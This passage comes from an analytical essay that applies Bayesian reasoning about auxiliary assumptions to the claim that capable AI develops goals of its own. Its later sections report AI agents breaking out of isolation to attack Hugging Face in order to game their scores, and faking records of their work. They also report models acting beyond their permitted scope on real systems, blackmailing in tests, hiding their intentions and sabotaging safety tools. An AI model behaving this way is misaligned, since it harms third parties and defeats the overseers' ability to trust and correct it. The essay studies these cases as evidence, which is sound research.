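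Carlsmith admits to swings of this kind. On some days he can't see how advanced AI could go well, and on others the argument for disaster strikes him as oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they're thinking about.

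## Whether the priors can be defended

A person can follow every rule for updating and still start from a bad prior. The first reader ends up assigning C a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.08, and neither makes a mistake in updating. Unless there is a reason to prefer one prior over the other, the calculation only replaces a disagreement about language models with a disagreement about what people should have believed before language models appeared.

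### Dorling's method as homework

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, develops the complaint that Dorling's method is a homework exercise in finding probabilities that produce a known answer. Some probabilities give the astronomers' verdict, but others give the opposite one.

The verdict reverses if the theory and the assumption swap both priors and likelihoods. When Dorling swapped only the priors, most of the blame still fell on the assumption. When Mayo swapped the likelihoods as well, the probability of Newton's theory fell from 0.6 to 0.003, while that of the assumption stayed near 0.9.

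Few astronomers could have defended those likelihoods, which imply that the moon's observed rate was fifty times less probable if Newton was right and friction mattered than if Newton was wrong. The same reversal for language models would mean that an unfair test would hardly ever come out negative when C is true, which is also implausible. So we have good reason to reject some of the possible numbers. But for AI, Mayo's objection holds without the full reversal, because the two readers can agree on every likelihood and still reach opposite conclusions from priors that both look reasonable.

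Mayo also says that the Bayesian version adds little to what Duhem had already said. Duhem wrote that a physicist who blames the hypothesis under test implicitly accepts everything else used in the prediction, and that the conclusion is only as good as the physicist's confidence in the rest. The thresholds improve on this by specifying how much confidence is enough, but they don't show whether anyone is justified in having that much.

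Mayo also distinguishes evidence against the auxiliary from a failure to show that it is true, which a low posterior can blur together. In Dorling's example, the probability of the assumption about friction drops to 0.003 without anyone having measured the tides. In Mayo's view, the moon's motion showed at most that astronomers could not yet rule friction out. Similarly, the first reader's probability for A falls from 0.5 to 0.17 without any study of what text prediction does to a model. A Bayesian can fairly answer that 0.17 is a guide to betting and not a discovery, but then defenders of C should not say that language models have turned out to be a bad test when their only evidence is E.

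### Unknown alternatives and hindsight

To apply Bayes' theorem to C, we need the probability of E if C is false. But "C is false" covers every alternative to C, including those nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate what an unstated theory predicts. Mayo mentions that the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended fairly low priors for the hypotheses under discussion, to leave room for unknown ones. Dorling left only 0.1 for all the alternatives to Newton's theory, including Einstein's, which nobody had yet conceived.

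Unknown alternatives affect the calculation through r, the rivals' share, and through the prior. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the first reader's final probability for C is between 0.67 and 0.80, and the second's is between 0.08 and 0.30. If the first reader takes Shimony's advice and lowers the prior for C from 0.8 to 0.6, the final probability when r is 1 is 0.43 rather than 0.67, so for this reader the prior matters more than r.

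Language models are a reason to take the advice. Before GPT-3, hardly anyone on either side expected predicting text to produce so much general ability, and people who missed that possibility have probably missed others. But the advice applies to A as well. Shanahan and colleagues published their account of chatbots as role-play in 2023, so nobody in 2019 could have cited it as a reason to doubt the test. A cautious person could still have allowed for a defect they had not thought of. If the first reader lowers the prior for A from 0.5 to 0.3 for that reason, and also lowers the prior for C to 0.6, the posterior for C is 0.51.

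Hindsight causes a different problem. Once people know a result, they can no longer treat it as uncertain, so they have to imagine how strongly they would have expected it beforehand. Dorling asked what odds a typical opponent of Newton would have accepted on the exact size of the moon's acceleration before anyone knew the moon was accelerating. Mayo has no idea how to answer that and doubts that the answer matters to a scientist who already has the result.

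The answer matters because a result favours one theory over another only if it was more probable under that theory. But Mayo is right that such estimates are hard to trust. Everyone who now estimates how likely E was if C is false already knows that the models showed no lasting goals, so it was worth checking r against what Karnofsky wrote in 2012 and Drexler in 2019. The priors for C and A need a similar check.

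### Three Bayesian replies

Dorling accepted that his solution depends on personalism, the view that probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief. For a strict personalist, rationality requires only consistency, so no consistent prior is correct or incorrect. This response to Mayo drops her question. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), Elliott Sober objects that such a solution has no normative force, because it gives nobody a reason to blame one hypothesis more than the other. An undecided person who watches the two readers calculate will learn what each should conclude, but not which of them to follow.

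A better reply is to look for conclusions that hold over a range of priors, as Howson and Urbach did to defend their verdict on Prout's hypothesis. This works for people whose priors are close to those of one reader or the other, but not for everyone in between. If any prior for C from 0.3 to 0.8 is defensible, and any prior for A from 0.5 to 0.8, then the posterior for C can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.67, and the only conclusion that holds across these ranges is that the probability of C should fall.

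Strevens looked for results that hold for any priors. One is that the probabilities of C and A cannot add to more than 1 once E has ruled out both being true. This limit excludes some combinations of beliefs, but it doesn't show that a prior of 0.8 for C was reasonable.

### What people had to go on before 2020

Newton's theory deserved its high prior because of evidence that didn't depend on the moon's acceleration. By the time Adams corrected Laplace's calculation, astronomers had been using the theory successfully for well over a century and had recently found Neptune with it.

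C had no comparable record in 2020. The theoretical arguments for it, mainly Omohundro's and Bostrom's, were better at explaining what an agent with goals would do than why a capable system would have goals. Humans and other animals were examples of capable systems with goals, but they all came from a single evolutionary process. There were also game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo chose long sequences of moves to win, so it had agency within the game. But its developers had trained it to win, and it could do nothing else, so it was weak evidence that generally capable systems develop their own goals.

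Theoretical arguments can support a prior, which is why a commenter on a forum that reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence on empirical evidence. Still, arguments that nobody has checked against a working system deserve less trust than a theory that has passed many tests. A prior of 0.8 for C reflects how convincing someone finds the arguments, and a sceptic's prior of 0.3 has no better track record.

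For A, the best check would be a statement from before 2020 about whether C would be weakened by the lack of goals in a system like GPT-4, which can write essays and pass exams but does nothing between prompts. No leading writer on either side seems to have made such a statement, though some made more general claims that bear on the question.

| Claim made before 2020 | What it suggests about A |
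|---|---|
| Omohundro: the drives will arise in every architecture, including neural networks | Supports A, since language models are neural networks |
| Yudkowsky: even an AI that only answers questions would need goals | Supports A, since a chatbot is close to such a system |
| A remark Yudkowsky praised: controlling the earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence | Supports A, since a program that understands English would be very capable |
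| Bostrom: a hostile AI would behave well while people could still stop it | Counts against A, since observers might miss its goals |

Three of the four suggest that language models would be a better test than many defenders of C later said they were. A defender could discount each of the three, since Omohundro and Yudkowsky were thinking of very advanced AI, and the remark about English sentences was a quip. But anyone who took all three at face value in 2019 could hardly have given A a probability below 0.7 if C was true. With A at 0.7, the probability of C falls from 0.8 to 0.55. The first reader's prior of 0.5 for A suits someone who believed C for narrower reasons, such as Ruthenis's comparison with human plotting. Ruthenis published that argument in 2023, after the models had surprised people.

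This means that low priors for A have little support from the period when they would have been most convincing. The main exception is the worry about concealment. The lack of early support doesn't show that anyone changed their prior dishonestly, because people can hold doubts that they never write down, and nobody had asked them about text predictors.

### The charge of explaining everything afterwards

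Barnett and colleagues think the missing record is part of a pattern. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, yet when new evidence seemed to go against their theory, they said it had been compatible all along. In their view, either Yudkowsky and Soares were reinterpreting their old claims or the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything, which leaves a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about the systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, and don't demand the superintelligence itself as proof.

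Defenders often reply that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. Anyone can be confident of losing to a top chess program without knowing what moves it will make. A chemist may know which compounds will be left when a reaction finishes without being able to observe the unstable ones that form along the way. Similarly, a theory about extremely capable AI might imply very little about GPT-4.

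The critics answer that we know how chess games and chemical reactions end because people have watched many of them. A theory about an endpoint also usually implies something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it should be next month. Barnett and colleagues expect the path to superintelligence to have many observable stages, because there is a wide range between an AI that anyone can switch off and one that nobody can stop. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could easily shut the company down, but it can't take over the world either.

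The asteroid is the better comparison for C. C concerns a tendency that comes with capability, so as systems get better at long and difficult projects, they should show more signs of having their own goals, unless developers prevent this. If those signs don't become more common, C should lose probability long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A defender can avoid that risk by saying C implies nothing about earlier systems, but then nothing those systems do can support C, and the defender's confidence has to come entirely from the prior.

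Part of the charge concerns the catastrophe claim, D, rather than C. Whether a theory is testable depends on the rival it is compared with. C and Karnofsky's picture of AI as a tool lead to different expectations about a capable system, so observations can favour one or the other. But someone who expects advanced AI to have its own goals, though harmless ones, accepts C and disputes only D. That person and someone who accepts both claims may expect to see much the same things until very late.

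### Starting from ignorance

With so little to support either prior, it is tempting to be neutral and give every open question a probability of one half. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows why this doesn't work. Grossi starts from a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who list four ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI:

1. Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
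2. People ban the research.
3. The AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

Grossi points out that some methods of detecting dangerous AI would themselves rely on AI with safe goals, which would not be available if the third way had failed. Dividing the methods equally into those that need safe AI and those that don't cuts the fourth way's chance of success to 25% and raises the chance of destruction to 9.4%. Dividing them into three kinds raises it to 10.4%. Allowing for unknown ways of surviving lowers the figure instead. Adding one, again at 50%, takes the original 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four takes it to 0.39%, yet all of these figures come from attempts to be neutral.

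The same thing happens with A. Someone who is neutral about whether language models were a fair test gives A a probability of 0.5. Someone who is neutral about each of the four conditions, and treats them as independent, gives A only 0.06. If both start with a probability of 0.5 for C, E lowers it to 0.33 for the first person and 0.48 for the second. Someone who tries to be neutral still chooses a prior by how they divide up the question, but people are less likely to notice that choice.

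The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects the use of such numbers in government. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable model. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no such basis, so they are guesses. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at less than a hundredth of that.

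Track records can't show whose guesses to trust either. The essay gives the example of a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a forecaster without that limit. The essay accepts such forecasts as an academic exercise, but argues that a government should be able to justify its policies to the people they burden, and that a guess doesn't provide that justification.

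This criticism is strong against precise figures for D but weaker against C. Developers keep building systems on which people can test C, so evidence about it can accumulate in a way that evidence about extinction, an unrepeatable event, cannot. A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to decide what to do, and even a decision to leave AI alone depends on a judgement about the risk.

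### Doing without priors

Sober himself proposes comparing only likelihoods. In his example, Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two companies made the test kit. With the first company's kit, a positive result is about 500 times (997/2) as probable if he has the disease as if he doesn't. With the second company's, it is about 200 times (990/5) as probable. The result therefore strongly favours the disease whichever kit was used, and Sober needs no prior for the disease or the kit to show this. The result is much weaker evidence about the kit, slightly favouring the first company's if Newman is ill and the second company's if he is well.

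We can treat E in the same way. Suppose, as before, that E has a probability of 0.1 if C and A are both true and 0.9 otherwise. If the test was fair, E counts against C by nine to one. If the test was unfair, E is equally likely whether or not C is true. So on these figures E never supports C, whatever anyone's priors are. E never supports A either, since it counts against A by nine to one if C is true and not at all if C is false.

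That result is useful, but it leaves two answers for C, nine to one and one to one, and choosing between them or averaging them requires a probability for A. The AI case also lacks an advantage of Sober's example, where a positive result has a definite probability if Newman is well, because the companies had tried their kits on a thousand people known to have tuberculosis and a thousand known not to. There is no definite probability of E if C is false, because "C is false" covers many different views, so the problem of unknown alternatives applies here too.

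### Testing the auxiliary directly

The companies learned how good their kits were before they tested Newman. Mayo similarly wants scientists to solve Duhem's problem by testing the auxiliary separately, in a way that doesn't depend on what they think of the main theory. In her terms, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if the test would very probably have gone against it had it been false.

Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as Newton's did, and the astronomers' results favoured Einstein. Several physicists tried to save Newton's theory by finding another cause for the extra bending. One of them, Oliver Lodge, hoped to communicate with his dead son through the ether, a substance that Newtonian physicists thought filled space. He was so confident in Newton's theory that Dorling's formula would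 have put nearly all the blame on the auxiliary. His colleagues examined each proposed cause and did not count his confidence as evidence. Anderson, for instance, suggested that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light. Critics showed that this would have required a large drop in temperature, which nobody had observed.

Einstein's supporters had to explain away a result too. One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, matched Newton's prediction. The astronomers rejected it because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror and changed the focus, which they had noted when they developed the plates. Newton's defenders had a strong motive to dispute this explanation but could find no fault with it, so people could agree about the mirror even if they disagreed about gravity.

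For language models, the comparable step is to check the four conditions for a fair test. Training goals into a model on purpose, as suggested earlier, would check the two that have little to do with C, namely whether chat left room for goals to show and whether observers would have noticed them. The person who gave C and each condition a probability of 0.8 ended with C at 0.70. If experiments confirmed both of these conditions, that person's probability for C would fall to 0.59. If they refuted either one, E would no longer count against C, and the probability would return to 0.80.

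Such results would narrow the disagreement without ending it, because testing A removes the need for a prior on A but not for a prior on C. If everyone knew that the test had been fair, and E had a one in ten chance if C was true and was certain if C was false, the first reader would end with C at 0.29 and the second at 0.04. If everyone knew that the test had been unfair, the two readers would return to their priors for C, 0.8 and 0.3.

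The other two conditions, that the models were capable enough and that predicting text can instil goals, are harder to separate from C. The most informative experiment would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results it achieves. Researchers would give a model trained only to predict text a set of tools and some long tasks, then train it by reinforcement learning on similar tasks and repeat the trial. They would look for goals that nobody had set and that persisted across tasks. If such goals appeared only after the reinforcement learning, this would suggest that text predictors had been a poor test, and C would gain support. If they did not appear even then, C would lose probability and its defenders would have one fewer auxiliary to blame. Both sides could record their predictions in advance, which nobody did for GPT-3.

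Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran an experiment of roughly this type. They gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed signs of things like avoiding shutdown, self-copying or deception. The earliest version, which had already learned from example answers, showed such signs in 25% of its answers. The figure rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. It then fell to 12% in the final version. For a larger model from the same family, the figure fell from 36% to 22% between the first and last of these stages.

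A simple version of C, that more training for results leads to more self-preservation and deception, fits the early rise but not the later fall. The fall is probably not due to chance, since all the reported p-values are below 0.05, although those in the abstract differ from those in the main text. The early peak is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version.

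The experiment also differs from the ideal one in ways that matter for C. It began with a model that had already been trained further after text prediction. The models wrote short answers and did not carry out long tasks. The length limit may also have had an effect, since a model that has learned to reason at length could run out of room before it states a plan. And the scenarios supplied the goals. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some prominent sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks about steps that people might not immediately notice. An answer that proposes a hidden step shows willingness to deceive for a goal the prompt has set, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own. As Alparslan and colleagues note, even the fall could mean only that the model had become less likely to express such reasoning.

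Another study, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models fail in a consistent direction. A system with a lasting goal of its own should tend to go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a confused one will go wrong in different ways. The study ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times on each task and measured how much of their error was inconsistent. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The inconsistent share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest.

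These models were trained by reinforcement learning, so the result counts somewhat against C even for systems that should be a better test than GPT-3. But exam questions and software repairs give a model little opportunity to pursue a stray goal, and a lot of confusion could hide a small consistent tendency. Hägele and colleagues also state, as background rather than as an experimental finding, that language models before reinforcement learning are "not optimizers" and have to be trained to act like them. If that is right, it supports the first reader's doubts about the test.

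Researchers also need to distinguish a lack of drive from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities when given a goal, and finds that most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, do not use them fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks for information about the goal in an agent's internal activity. Its agent handled tasks that required intermediate goals well, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Both studies concern goals supplied by the task, but their methods would still help with condition 1. They could show whether an early model failed at long projects because it lacked the ability or because it did not persist.

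The starting model for the full comparison has to be chosen carefully, because developers now often teach models to act as agents before reinforcement learning begins. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a model whose basic training had five stages, the last three of which included data resembling records of agents at work. By the end of that training, the model is no longer much like GPT-3, so the comparison should start from a version from the second stage or earlier.

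The two versions may also reach different situations during a long task, which makes their behaviour hard to compare. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) addresses this problem for performance by using handoffs between versions to test whether reinforcement learning helps an agent reach better positions or act better from a given one. A study of goals could similarly pause a task halfway, give both versions the same history, and tell them that the user no longer wants the result. A version with only the user's goal should then stop working on the task.

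## Replacing the failed assumption, and what AI agents added

Laudan complained that a defender of C who only declares A false leaves the anomaly unexplained. A replacement auxiliary assumption supplies the explanation. For example, if the models of 2020 to 2023 were too weak for C to apply to them, C no longer conflicts with E.

When an assumption fails, people can always invent a replacement. Bayesians have a way to tell which replacements deserve belief before the truth is known.

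### Good and desperate rescues

Howson and Urbach judge a replacement assumption by how probable it is given the evidence, including the failure that prompted it. Suppose the baker with the flat cake suspects the thermostat, and half of faulty ovens have a bad thermostat. The baker had trusted the oven at 0.6, so the thermostat explanation had a probability of 0.2 before the cake and 0.38 after it. Another baker got the recipe from a stranger and trusted it at only 0.4, but trusted the oven at 0.95. This baker can also blame the thermostat, but the probability of that explanation rises only from 0.025 to 0.037.

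Strevens adds an account of when a replacement will do well. After E, the defender's story is that C is true and the test was unfair. The critic's story is that C is false and the test was fair. In the notation of Dorling's formulas, E has probability q on the defender's story and r × q on the critic's. Multiplying each by its prior and dividing one by the other gives:

P(C true, A false | E) / P(C false, A true | E) = o(C) / (r × o(A))

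When r is 1, the choice between the two hypotheses depends only on their prior odds. Giving up the auxiliary to rescue the core is good if the core was much more probable than the auxiliary, and desperate if it was much less probable. For the moon, where r was also very small, the ratio was 300 to 1 in favour of keeping Newton's theory and giving up the assumption about friction.

In 1845 astronomers had excellent evidence for Newton's theory but little evidence that there were only seven planets, since William Herschel had discovered the seventh only in 1781. Proposing an eighth planet was therefore a good way to rescue the theory, even before anyone had seen Neptune. Gershman uses the case to show that assumptions invented to save a theory can lead to discoveries. Proposing the planet Vulcan was reasonable by the same standard, although Vulcan turned out not to exist.

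When r is 1, the defender's story is four times as probable as the critic's for the first reader, who had odds of 4 on C and 1 on A. The rescue is therefore good, though far less secure than the one in the moon example. For the second reader, who had odds of 0.43 on C and 4 on A, the critic's story is about nine times as probable as the defender's, so any replacement is desperate. Someone who started with C at 0.7 and A at 0.6 gets a ratio of 1.6 to 1, which makes the rescue neither good nor desperate. These verdicts depend on the priors, so a reader who was wrong to trust C so much in 2019 will also be wrong to call the rescue good.

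E does not help to choose between replacements if it is equally probable under every remaining combination, because it then multiplies the probability of each replacement by the same number, 1.67 for the first reader and 1.32 for the second. If each reader had divided the probability of an unfair test equally among three explanations, each explanation would rise from 0.17 to 0.28 for the first reader and from 0.07 to 0.09 for the second. The first reader is now 83% sure that something was wrong with the test but doesn't think any one explanation is likely.

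### Three explanations and a new prediction

The three explanations are that the models were not capable enough, that text prediction was the wrong kind of training, and that the models had goals but hid them. (We leave out the possibility that chat gave the models no opportunity to show their goals.) All three fit GPT-4 about equally well. From about 2024, developers increasingly trained language models by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks with tools. If C is true, the explanations differ on how likely the resulting agents were to show aims that nobody had requested.

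If text prediction had been the wrong kind of training, such aims were likely, because reinforcement learning on long tasks was the missing kind. If capability had been too low, such aims were about as likely as not, since the new agents were stronger but perhaps still not strong enough. If the earlier models had hidden their goals, the later ones would probably have hidden theirs too. The table uses illustrative probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for these three cases and gives the explanations equal prior weight.

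| Explanation, supposing C is true | Weight before | Probability of unrequested aims | Weight if such aims appear | Weight if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability was too low | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The training was of the wrong kind | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Goals were hidden | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Unrequested aims would favour the explanation about training. If none had appeared, defenders of C would have had to rely mostly on hidden goals, the explanation that is hardest to test. Blaming the training was therefore riskier, which counts in its favour. In Lakatos's terms it is progressive, because it led to a new prediction.

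Anyone who chooses these probabilities now has already seen the agents, so hindsight may have influenced the 0.8. The weights are also conditional on C being true, so a shift from one explanation to another does not by itself make C more probable. Whether C becomes more probable depends on how likely the same behaviour was if C is false.

### What the agents did

The largest incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined it for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally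 impossible. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

These agents clearly had agency. They assigned one another parts of the work and kept returning to the same target over several days as their plans failed. A defender of C can still argue that GPT-4 was a poor test of C because it was too weak for such work, but can't easily say the same of these agents.

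It is less clear whether the agents had goals of their own. OpenAI had given them scored tasks, and they pursued the score by means nobody had approved. In one sense the aim was unrequested, since nobody had asked them to pass by cheating, but it came from the task. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, which is surprising if each wanted only to pass its own task. But some of those agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer, so they had little to lose.

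The incident is also evidence about concealment. Agents tried to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly thought the scorer would read them. Agents had faked some of the record, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. So agents in 2026 would try to hide what they were doing when it seemed useful, though we can infer little about GPT-3 from this. These agents also discussed their plans at length in messages and reasoning that investigators could later read, which we would not expect from a system with well-hidden goals.

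Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real system thinking that it is doing what the testers asked, in which case the attack is not evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

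In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs, too many to dismiss as a fluke, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. But the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

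People have disagreed about how to describe these cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of this type were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached a real system, but not what it chose to do there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fuller diagnosis, blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults are dangerous, but the testers supplied the narrow task, so the faults fit a system that pursues a given goal too hard at least as well as they fit one with goals of its own.

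The same is true of the milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For instance, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and got around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents. In most cases Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, as an overeager employee might.

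Some experiments come closer to testing C. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper on an experimental model trained on coding tasks like those used to develop Claude. The model cheated on the tasks. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. This supports the explanation that earlier models had the wrong kind of training, but one experiment can show only that this model's kind of training sometimes has this effect, not how often.

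Anthropic has also published case studies of models that acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Protecting another model is hard to explain as an attempt to finish the user's task, but imitation might explain it, as it may explain Claude models' blackmail in earlier tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and reported that newer models no longer behave this way.

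If that is right, both sides have a problem. Critics can say that the model had learned a familiar character from stories and that its behavior doesn't reflect a general tendency of capable AI. But nobody had asked for that character, so text prediction can leave a model with unwelcome dispositions. That weakens the claim that text prediction was the wrong kind of training to produce goals, which makes it harder to defend the core claim by blaming GPT-4's training.

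### Why the risk was still low

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. In October 2026, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or training would have justified the same conclusion. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report, which they considered far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

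This judgement is about D rather than C. A system can be too weak to cause a catastrophe and still be capable enough for C to apply. A defender of C therefore can't use the judgement to show that agents in 2026 were too weak to have goals, and a critic can't use it to show that they had none. It lowers the probability of a catastrophe in the near future, but it will become less reassuring as the models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its case that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

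METR had reasoned similarly a year earlier. In an October 2025 review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but METR thought this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities and partly from experience with earlier models.

METR (2026) reviewed a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. That risk leaves the hidden-goals explanation possible only because it makes reassuring tests less informative, and it is not evidence that there were goals to hide.

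### Agency by design

Since 2023, C's rival has changed to the view that agency appears only where developers build it in. It extends Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, and it explains the whole period simply. On this view, GPT-3 had no goals because nobody gave it any, and the agents of 2026 pursue goals because developers trained them to. OpenAI described one of the models in the Hugging Face incident as "highly-persistent". So the persistence of agents now does not favour C over this rival.

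How surprising recent incidents are depends heavily on what "build in" means. It could mean that systems have only the goals their developers *intend*. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, and Anthropic did not intend a coding model to sabotage safety tools, so on this reading such behaviour should be rare. It could also mean that systems have whatever goals their training *rewards*. On this reading, an agent rewarded for passing scores will seek them even when it can get them only by cheating, so the Hugging Face attack is not very surprising.

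Once E has nearly ruled out C and A together, the probability of unrequested aims if C is true is 0.5, the average over the three explanations. The Bayes factor for C is 0.5 divided by the probability of such aims if the rival is true. The next table applies this factor to both readers' probabilities for C after E, with r at 1. The numbers are still illustrative.

| Probability of unrequested aims if C is false | Bayes factor | First reader: C | Second reader: C | First reader: C if no such aims had appeared |
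|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.08 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

As with early capability, a factor of 2 would return the first reader to their starting probability, and the second reader would need a factor of 5. For each factor, the last column shows what the first reader's probability for C would have been if the agents had behaved well. If the first reader claims a factor of 5 for the agents' behaviour, they should accept that good behaviour would have lowered their probability to 0.53.

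A factor of 5 might be fair if the only alternative to C were that systems have the goals their developers intend, but many people who deny C would have expected training to have side effects. Suppose half the probability of not-C belongs to the view that systems have only intended goals, under which unrequested aims have a probability of 0.1. The other half belongs to the view that systems have whatever goals their training rewards, under which the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.3, so the factor is 1.7. The first reader ends at 0.77 and the second at 0.125. Within not-C, the probability of the view that training rewards create the goals rises from 50% to 83%.

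The agents are strong evidence against the idea that developers get only the goals they intend, but much weaker evidence for C. The Hugging Face attack counts strongly against intended goals but hardly helps distinguish C from rewarded goals. Claude's actions on real websites do not distinguish C well from either alternative, because an assistant that was eager to finish a user's task and had poor judgement would do the same. Even this weak evidence is in doubt in the cases where Claude believed it was in a simulation. The experimental coding model is better evidence because the coding tasks did not reward its sabotage, but someone could reply that it had learned a general habit of cheating. Together, the incidents seem to justify a factor between 1 and 2, probably nearer to 1 for anyone who already expected reward training to go wrong in this way.

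That is a smaller gain for C than the incidents first suggest, but the view that rewarded training creates goals still shares a good deal with C. On that view, a standard way of making AI capable at long tasks also gives it aims that nobody chose, though capability itself does not tend to bring them. If developers could make equally capable systems without rewarding results, we should expect those systems to have such aims only if C is right. But if developers have no practical alternative to rewarding results, the two views give nearly the same forecast for the systems that people will actually build, and someone worried about D may not care much which is right.

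The evidence would clearly favour C only if researchers found goals that training did not reward and that a system keeps after its task is over. The July agents pursued the same aim for days, but they were working on similar tasks with the same kind of score. Activity on their main message board had dropped sharply by the end of July 13, after many of their runs had ended. Nobody has shown that any of them would have kept seeking a passing score on a task after that task was over.

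### Counting each observation once

The seven hundred agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face are not seven hundred independent pieces of evidence. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of it probably came from copies of one other model. Many of the copies had the same problem, an impossible task, and they read one another's messages. Once a few had decided to attack, it was not very surprising that others joined in.

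As with the baker's second cake from the same oven, we can multiply two Bayes factors only if the observations are independent assuming a given hypothesis is true. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* applies this rule to good news about AI. Someone who was surprised that training on human ratings could control GPT-4 so well should not be surprised again whenever researchers find another way to adjust the same model, because a model that responds to one method will probably respond to others. The post also describes how people come to feel they have overwhelming evidence when they are repeatedly remembering one impression.

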